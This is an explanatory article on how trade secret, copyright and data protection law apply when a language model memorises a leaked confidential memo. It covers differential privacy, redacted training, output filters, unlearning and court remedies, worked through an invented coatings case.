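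Copyright and trade secret claims also differ in what the developer must have known. In American law, someone can infringe copyright without knowing it, so a court may never ask what the developer knew. The coatings firm could persuade a court that the weights contain its memo and still lose its trade secret claim because the developer had no reason to suspect a leak.

If American courts adopt the test that Lemley and Cooper predict, copyright and trade secret law will become more alike, because text that is easy to extract may also be readily ascertainable. But a copyright owner can use the original text to guide the extraction, whereas secrecy depends on what a competitor without the memo could find.

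European data protection law applies a standard closer to the secrecy test. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, said that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting people's data directly from the model, or of getting it through queries, is insignificant. The Board said regulators should consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking into account the cost, time and technology needed.

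Those factors resemble the ones courts use to decide whether a secret is readily ascertainable, but the threshold is very different. A one-in-50 chance that a determined expert could recover someone's medical details is not insignificant, but a coatings secret that only one expert in 50 could recover may still be hard to ascertain. The Board's opinion also concerns harm to the person whose data the model retained, whether or not competitors would profit from that data.

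A developer should take consistent positions on data protection and trade secrets. If it has told a data protection regulator that outsiders have almost no chance of extracting training data, the coatings firm will quote that statement when the developer argues that anyone could get the firm's process settings from the model. The developer might be able to reply that personal data and process settings are different, but only if it tested whether each could be extracted.

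### Source records, screening and audits

Records of where the training data came from are usually the developer's best evidence. A complete list of web addresses, collection dates and file hashes can show that the memo was never in the data, which a negative membership test cannot do. If the memo was there, the records can show how many copies the developer used and when in training. They can also show whether the developer bought the data from a supplier that promised it had checked the data.

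Gaps in the records weaken this evidence. A developer that deleted its raw crawl years ago under a normal storage policy can explain why, but one that deletes it after receiving the firm's letter risks being accused of destroying evidence. Public pressure for better records is growing. In July 2026 the Knight First Amendment Institute defended California's training-data transparency law before the Ninth Circuit (Knight Institute, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026).

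Removing duplicates is good practice because models memorise repeated passages more easily. *Provably Confidential Language Modelling* (Zhao, Li and Wang, 2022) cites studies in which models trained without duplicates repeated memorised text less often and were at least as accurate. If 40 websites had mirrored the coatings memo, removing 39 copies could make memorisation much less likely, but removing duplicates would not help if the crawler had found the memo only once.

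A filter for confidential documents could catch the memo if it had a confidentiality notice on the first page. The developer should record what the filter looked for and how often it missed test documents. But if the filter flagged the memo and the developer trained on it anyway, the firm would have some of the evidence of knowledge that xAI lacked. The developer still should not avoid filters, because a court could treat that as deliberate blindness, especially if other developers commonly used them.

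An extraction audit before release can show that the developer took care, but the developer cannot test for a secret that nobody has told it about. After the firm's letter, the developer can test for the four settings directly. A court should give an audit little weight if it consisted of a few questions that a chatbot refused to answer, because failed extraction attempts are weak evidence, as explained earlier.

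Query logs can show what people received from the model. A neutral expert could search a hosted provider's logs for answers containing all four settings. Finding none in complete logs would be good evidence that the hosted service had not disclosed the combination. If the search found that three competitors had received it, the firm would have evidence against the developer but would find it harder to prove that the settings were still secret. Deleted logs can't establish whether the combination was disclosed, and the developer has no logs of queries run on downloaded weights.

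### Differential privacy

Some training methods can limit what a model learns from any one document, even if nobody knows which documents are sensitive. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee of this kind. In its pure form, adding or removing one document changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$. If $D$ and $D'$ are collections that differ by one document, $M$ is the training process and $S$ is any set of outcomes, then

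$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives more protection. At $\varepsilon=0$ the document has no effect, and at $\varepsilon=1$ it can make an outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely. If the collection contains $k$ copies of the document, the limit applies once for each copy, so together they can make an outcome at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$ times as likely.

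Suppose a model trained without the invented memo chooses each of the four settings at random from 20 plausible values. It would get all four right in one answer out of 160,000, on average. The table shows the highest probability of getting all four right that the guarantee allows once the memo is in the training data.

| $\varepsilon$ | Copies of the memo | Maximum increase | Highest probability of all four settings |
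|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.7 times | 1 in 59,000 |
| 1 | 4 | 55 times | 1 in 2,900 |
| 1 | 12 | 163,000 times | No useful limit |
| 8 | 1 | 2,981 times | 1 in 54 |
| 8 | 2 | 8.9 million times | No useful limit |

If the training data contains one copy of the memo and $\varepsilon=1$, the developer has excellent evidence that the memo made hardly any difference to the model. It could present this evidence without seeing the memo, whereas every extraction test requires seeing it. With a dozen copies the guarantee is worthless, so the developer also has to show how it removed duplicates.

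These are upper limits, and the real effect may be far smaller. Zhao and colleagues note that differential privacy has prevented extraction in experiments even at an $\varepsilon$ of 8 or 16, which theorists consider too weak a guarantee. The limits are also averages over all the models that training might have produced, so they do not completely rule out a model that, by chance, gives the settings often.

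Developers normally use a slightly weaker version of the guarantee, which adds a small probability $\delta$ to the right-hand side of the formula. The usual training method caps how much each example can change the weights at each step and adds random noise. The cap and the noise both make it harder for the model to learn rare facts, including useful ones, so the model often performs noticeably worse.

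Google showed in September 2025 that a developer can train a whole language model this way. Its open-weight model, VaultGemma, has one billion parameters and a guarantee of $\varepsilon\le 2$ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google found no detectable memorisation in a known-opening test, but the model performed only about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. The 1,600-token coatings memo would not fit into one sequence, so the guarantee for the whole memo would be weaker than the published figure. If the passage with the settings fell within a single sequence, training on that passage could make the model at most about 7.4 times as likely to give the settings, apart from the tiny $\delta$.

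### Redacting secrets before training

Differential privacy treats every sentence as sensitive, although most sentences contain no secrets. In 2022, Zhao and colleagues proposed a more selective method called confidentially redacted training. Their software first masks every repeat of a sentence after its first occurrence, then masks anything a detector labels confidential. A second, more cautious detector divides the remaining text into sentences that are probably safe and sentences that might contain a secret. The model trains normally on the first group and with differential privacy on the second.

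They also changed what the guarantee protects. Ordinary differential privacy means the model should behave almost the same whether or not a document was in the training data. Under their definition, the document can be in the data, but the model should behave almost as if the secret in it had been masked. An outsider might learn that the firm had a memo about curing, but not the curing temperature.

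Better detection improves the guarantee. If the detector misses a share $\gamma$ of secrets, the effective $\varepsilon$ for a secret drawn at random falls to

$$\log\bigl(1+\gamma(e^{\varepsilon}-1)\bigr)$$

With $\varepsilon=1$ and a detector that misses 10% of secrets, the maximum increase falls from 2.7 times to about 1.17 times. But this figure is an average over the secrets the detector catches and those it misses. If it misses a secret in a coatings firm's memo, the limit for that secret is still 2.7 times, and even that limit holds only if the cautious detector sends the sentence to the private group.

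In tests on two small collections of customer-service dialogues, the method produced models that predicted text almost as well as ordinary ones. Those dialogues contain secrets that software can recognise, such as a number that follows "My SSN is". But software cannot tell from the words "cure at 185°C" whether they are a valuable secret or an instruction printed on a paint tin, and a developer that masked every temperature would make its model much worse at chemistry.

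Large developers have mostly chosen simpler measures. Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 describes removing duplicates by web address, document and line, and excluding sites with a lot of personal information. Google's 2025 report on Gemma 3 gives the results of known-opening tests and reports that a scan of the memorised text found no personal information. These are precautions, but neither company's filters for personal information would detect a process setting.

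## Removing the text and choosing a remedy

Stopping a model from repeating a memorised secret is much easier than removing the secret from its weights. For a hosted model, stopping the output may be enough, because competitors can reach the weights only through the provider. Once strangers have downloaded the weights, the secret's owner has to rely on court orders against particular people and on compensation.

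### What each step does to secrecy

Besides having the page and the crawler's copy deleted, the owner should ask search engines to delete any cached copy, which Rowe notes may remain after the page has gone. Removing these copies does not change a model already trained on the memo. But it stops other developers from training on the memo, and a rival who gets four settings from the model can no longer check them against it.

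| Step | Effect on a hosted model | Effect on weights already downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the page and its copies | None on this model, but later models may never see the text | None |
| Block certain outputs | Can preserve secrecy if the filter also catches reworded answers | None, because users can run the model without the filter |
| Unlearning | Makes the text harder to extract, though it may return | None, unless users switch to the new version |
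| Retrain without the document | Removes what the model learned from it, if no other copies remain | None |
| Withdraw the model | Ends extraction through the service | Stops only new downloads from the developer |

Output filters are the quickest of these to set up. Some AI companies stop a model once it has copied more than a certain number of words, but four process settings would fall well below any such limit. A filter for the invented memo would have to look for the settings themselves. It can't block every answer that mentions 185°C, so it would probably look for several of the settings together. A patient user might get round that by asking about one setting at a time. The provider also has to store the settings, or a coded form of them, in the filter, so the coatings firm should get a confidentiality agreement before supplying them.

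A provider that lets customers fine-tune its model should also apply the filter to the customers' versions, because fine-tuning has led chat models to reproduce book passages they had stopped producing.

### How unlearning works

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not seen certain data. Exact unlearning guarantees that the document has no remaining influence, and the obvious way to do this is to retrain the model without it. Researchers have proposed splitting the training data into parts and training a separate model on each, so that the developer has to retrain only the model whose part contained the document. Large language models normally learn from all their data together, so their developers would have to repeat the whole training run. Most would not do that for one document, but they can easily leave it out of the next model's training data.

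Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights and offers no such guarantee. Two Microsoft researchers, Russinovich and Salem (2025), in *Obliviate*, describe a method that stops a model from reciting a text. It goes through the text and picks out one token after every five. For each of these, it takes the model's ten most probable tokens, deletes the top one and scales up the other nine to fill the gap. Further training then moves the model towards the new probabilities, while a second term in the formula keeps its predictions for the remaining tokens close to what they were:

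$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda_f\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}+\lambda_m\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{maintain}}$$

The two $\lambda$ values set the weight of each aim. Suppose that when the model reaches the curing temperature in the invented memo, it gives 185 a probability of 0.80, 180 a probability of 0.08 and 190 a probability of 0.04, with the remaining 0.08 spread over seven other values. Without 185, the target becomes 0.40 for 180, 0.20 for 190 and 0.40 for the seven other values combined.

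To test the method, Russinovich and Salem trained four models with six to eight billion weights until they could recite ten invented articles of about 380 words each. They prompted the models with text from several places in each article and recorded the closest match. The longest matching sequence averaged more than 360 words before treatment and was four or five words afterwards. For passages from well-known books that the models had memorised in their original training, the longest match fell to two to five words.

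The researchers say that scores on four standard tests fell by less than 1%. That is true of most of the scores they list, but one model, Qwen, lost about two percentage points on Winogrande, a test of common-sense reasoning. Removing ten texts caused only a small loss, but a developer that received thousands of removal requests would need to know whether such losses add up.

### Why Obliviate does not suit a trade secret

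Russinovich and Salem designed their method for copyright, so they wanted the model to lose only a text's wording and keep its meaning. The coatings firm needs the model to lose the settings themselves, however they are worded. The researchers acknowledge that someone could recover information from a treated model by asking it a series of yes-or-no questions.

The method could also miss the settings. If each setting is a single token and the method picks one token in six, there is about a 48% chance that it picks none of the four ($(5/6)^4$). It also skips the tokens the model has memorised best, those it predicts with a probability of 100%, because there is no sensible alternative to promote. A developer that knows the settings could target them directly. But if it pushes the probability of 185 far below those of 184 and 186, someone who ranks the possible temperatures by probability may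 notice the gap and guess why it is there.

A rival with the model from both before and after the removal has an even better method: it could put plausible temperatures into both versions and see which temperature became much less probable. Russinovich and Salem cite research showing that even exact unlearning can reveal what was removed to someone who can compare the two versions. Outsiders rarely have both versions of a hosted model, but anyone who kept the old download of an open-weight model can compare it with the new one. A corrected release could therefore help a rival find the settings, especially if the developer announces what it has corrected.

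### Testing whether the text has gone

The best standard for judging unlearning is a model trained in the same way but without the document. If the developer has no such model, the tester can use an earlier one instead. The tester should compare the unlearned model with this reference on the settings themselves, alone and in combination, as well as on copied sentences.

The tester should then train the model a little further and repeat the tests. Evaluations in 2025 and 2026 have repeatedly found that further training can bring back material that unlearning seemed to have removed, sometimes even when the new training text is only loosely related to it. In those cases the unlearning had only hidden the text. That may still be good enough for a hosted model that nobody outside the company can retrain, but it is not enough for an open-weight model, which any user can train further.

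Unlearning can also destroy evidence. Russinovich and Salem measured memorisation by how short a prompt could make a model produce a passage. *Harry Potter* sentences that counted as memorised before unlearning no longer did afterwards. Before the coatings firm asks the developer to change the weights, it should make sure that someone keeps a sealed copy of the originals.

### Showing that the danger is concrete

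An American owner can seek a court order before the secret gets out. Under the U.S. Code's *Civil proceedings* section, 18 U.S.C. 1836, a court may forbid "actual or threatened misappropriation" and may order someone to take active steps to protect a secret. It could, for example, order a provider to install a filter or delete the memo from its crawl archive. To get an order before trial, the owner normally has to show that it will probably suffer harm that money could not repair.

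The owner failed to do this in *UEC Holdings v. Hatcher*, the September 2026 ruling that also rejected a broad forensic search. An electrical construction company and its parent accused a former executive of passing pricing information to his next employer. The trial judge barred both defendants from working for one of the company's customers. According to WilmerHale, the Sixth Circuit threw out the ban because the predicted harm was speculative. The company did not seem to have the capacity for that customer's future work, the defendants had taken no business from it, and nobody alleged that the misappropriation was continuing.

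The company in *Hatcher* failed because of what its evidence showed, not because the Sixth Circuit demands unusually strong proof. Four months earlier, in *PCC Airfoils v. Daugherty*, the court had reversed a judge who refused an order against an engineer who took a new job after 26 years with PCC. Butzel's *Sixth Circuit Rejects Heightened Evidentiary Standard for Preliminary Injunctions* (2026) explains that judges should balance likely success, irreparable harm and the other usual factors, without requiring clear and convincing evidence of each.

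The kind of harm also matters. Holland & Knight (2026) report that the Eighth Circuit upheld a refusal to issue an order against Commerce Bank, which had allegedly reverse engineered a supplier's software platform. The supplier had mostly complained of lost profits, lower prices and lost customers, which a court can usually compensate with money. The coatings firm should emphasise that it would lose its secret permanently, and mention lost sales only as a consequence.

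A firm that says only that its memo "may be in the model" would probably do no better than the company in *Hatcher*. Its case would be much stronger if it could show that the model gives all four settings at a measured rate, that people in the coatings trade use the model, and that the provider has refused to act. A scheduled release of the weights would make the danger more urgent.

The federal act also allows a court to seize property without warning the other side, but only in extraordinary circumstances. The secret's owner must show that the person holding it would evade an ordinary order, and would hide or destroy the material if warned. A thief with a laptop might do this, but an established AI company is unlikely to wipe its servers. Seizing a model that thousands of customers use would also harm people who had done nothing wrong.

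### Orders that last as long as the head start

Someone who misuses a secret gets to market sooner than an honest competitor would, and courts can remove that advantage without imposing a permanent ban. Under section 3426.2 of the California Civil Code, a court ends an injunction on request once the secret has ceased to exist, but can extend it for long enough to remove the commercial advantage. The federal act has no equivalent provision and leaves the terms to what the court considers reasonable.

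In *K-2 Ski Company v. Head Ski Co Inc*, a former K-2 employee had disclosed ski-making secrets to Head. After a court-appointed expert made detailed findings, the trial court barred Head from using one secret for one year and another for two. The different periods make sense if an honest competitor would have needed longer to work out one secret than the other.

Suppose a rival in the invented case steals the memo and starts selling an identical coating in March. The settings become public in September. An honest competitor who read them then would need four months to adapt its production line, so an order that keeps the rival out of the market until January removes the rival's advantage. If the settings had stayed secret, the order might last the fourteen months the rival would have needed to find them itself.

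This remedy suits a rival manufacturer better than an AI developer. The developer does not sell coatings, and training on one memo among billions of documents gave it no head start over other developers. An order against the developer should therefore aim to stop disclosure.

### Money

Under the federal act, the owner can recover its actual loss, plus any of the defendant's profit not already counted in that loss. Suppose the hypothetical rival took sales that would have earned the firm $900,000, and earned another $400,000 from customers the firm would never have served. The firm could claim $1.3 million. If the rival acted wilfully and maliciously, the court could add up to twice that amount, for a total of up to $3.9 million. Instead of measuring loss and profit, the court can award a reasonable royalty, roughly what the defendant would have paid for a licence.

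A royalty may be the most realistic measure against a liable developer, since nobody can say how much of its revenue one memo produced. But the royalty could also be hard to set, because although a coatings manufacturer would pay to use the memo's four settings, an AI developer would have left the memo out of its training data.

The EU Trade Secrets Directive requires courts to award damages against an infringer who knew or ought to have known that it was acting unlawfully. A developer that stopped promptly after the firm's letter would probably owe little or nothing under either law. The contractor is the more obvious defendant because it broke its promise, but Rowe warns that winning against the person who leaked a secret can achieve little if that person cannot pay.

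### Orders to delete data and models

The Directive lets a court order an infringer to destroy all or part of an electronic file "containing or embodying" the secret. A crawl archive that includes the memo is clearly such a file. Whether a file of weights is one too depends on the same kind of evidence that differed between the Munich and London copyright cases. The court can also order the infringer to recall infringing goods, destroy them or change them to remove their "infringing quality". If weights count as goods, successful unlearning would be such a change.

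Before making any of these orders, the court must consider whether it is proportionate, including its effect on third parties and the public. Destroying a model with millions of users to protect four coating settings would be hard to justify if a filter or a new version would be enough. Destroying a small model that a competitor had fine-tuned on the firm's stolen files would be easier to justify, since most of what the fine-tuning added may come from those files.

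American regulators have already required companies to delete models. In a 2021 settlement, the Federal Trade Commission made the photo company Everalbum delete facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos, along with some of the photos and data. The order shows that deletion is a practical remedy when one company holds the models. But Everalbum agreed to the order, the case concerned consumer protection, and the photos were central to what the models did. No court seems to have ordered a developer to delete a general-purpose language model because it had memorised a trade secret.

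### Who stays liable once the secret is public

Once a secret becomes public, later readers can generally use it, but several American courts have refused to let the person who leaked it do the same. *Underwater Storage v. United States Rubber* (1966) concerned an underwater system for storing strategic materials. The federal appeals court in Washington reasoned that the rest of the world might be free to copy a secret once it was out, but that this should not protect whoever had misappropriated it. In *Syntex v. Tsuetaki* (1983), the Seventh Circuit held that wrongdoers could not rely on their own unlawful publication, because they would otherwise profit from it.

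Other courts disagree. Seyfarth's *California Appellate Court Rules Publication of Trade Secrets Even Without Owner Consent* (2019) describes a case in which the company Intellisoft relied on *Syntex*. The California court rejected its argument and held that information loses the essential quality of a trade secret once it is public, no matter who published it.

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition* (1995), an influential summary of American law, is closer to California's position. It says that protection ends when secrecy does, but that a defendant remains liable for any earlier unauthorised use or disclosure. It adds that in many of the stricter cases the information was only theoretically available to the public, so the owner would have won under either rule.

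The hypothetical contractor is liable for the original leak on both views, provided the settings were secret at the time. The courts would therefore differ only over whether the contractor could start making the coating itself after everyone else had learned how. Even in California, a court could bar it from doing so for long enough to remove its head start.

Under the Directive, a defendant can have an order against it lifted once the information is no longer secret, but only if the loss of secrecy is not directly or indirectly attributable to that defendant. A developer that knowingly released weights containing the settings could not have an order lifted on the ground that its own release had made the settings public.

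Innocent users are not liable until they have reason to know of the breach. If the settings are already public by then, there is no longer a secret to misuse, but if they are still secret, the user may have to stop using them. European courts can let an innocent user pay compensation instead if stopping would cause disproportionate harm, as it might for a chemist who got the settings from a model and spent $2 million on a new oven. The compensation cannot exceed the licence fees for the period for which use could have been banned. American courts can also allow continued use for a royalty, but the federal act limits this to exceptional circumstances.

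A court cannot solve the problem by banning everyone because, as Rowe points out, an order does not bind members of the public who are neither parties to the case nor acting with one. It would therefore not reach unknown people who have downloaded a model.

### The invented memo on a hosted model, found within a week

Suppose the developer has released the model only as a hosted service. Six days later, a coatings chemist working for the firm under a confidentiality agreement asks it ordinary questions, and one of its 50 answers contains all four settings. The firm writes to the provider the next day.

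The provider should block answers that combine the settings, preserve the original weights and logs, and search the logs. If the logs show that users asked 20 similar questions during the week and no user received all four settings, the combination has probably not reached a competitor through the model. If the filter works, the firm has a good chance of keeping its secret even though the weights still contain it. The provider can leave the memo out of its next model and then retire this one, keeping only a sealed copy as evidence.

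If the provider refuses to act, the firm can give a court a specific estimate of the risk. At 20 questions a week, with one answer in 50 giving the complete combination, the service would disclose it about 21 times a year. The firm should ask for a filter and a ban on releasing the weights, which would place little burden on the provider. If it asked the court to shut down the whole service, the court would be more likely to find the remedy disproportionate.

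The firm would probably recover little money from the provider for the first week, because the provider had no reason to know about the leak. If the logs showed that a competitor had received all four settings, the firm would want to notify that competitor before it spent money using them. The provider might refuse to identify its customer without a court order.

### The invented memo in open weights, found after a year

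Suppose the developer released the weights, and the firm discovers the problem a year later, after 400,000 downloads. The developer can take the model off its download page, but other sites may host copies, and people may have built new models from it that retain the settings.

If tests show that the settings are still very hard to extract, the firm should avoid drawing attention to them. It could ask the developer to withdraw the model without publicly explaining why, and to leave the memo out of the next model's training data. Releasing a corrected version of the same model would be risky because rivals could compare it with the old one. A court could order the developer to stop distributing the weights if the developer now knows about the breach, but the order would help less if many copies were already in circulation.

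If any chemist can readily get the settings from the model, an order against the developer would achieve almost nothing. The firm could then only claim money, and the developer would probably not owe any for the original release if it knew nothing of the leak at the time. A claim over downloads after the firm's letter could still fail, because the settings may no longer have been secret by then.

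The contractor is still liable for the leak, as is any rival that knew about the breach and used the settings while they were still secret. The firm could seek damages from both and an order removing the rival's head start. An innocent competitor that learned the settings from the model after they had become readily ascertainable would owe nothing.

The firm should not delay its claims. Under the federal act, it has three years to sue from when it discovered the misappropriation or should have discovered it with reasonable diligence. A court might decide that this period began, for the claim against the contractor, when the firm should have noticed the file on the public server, which could be well over a year before it tested the model.
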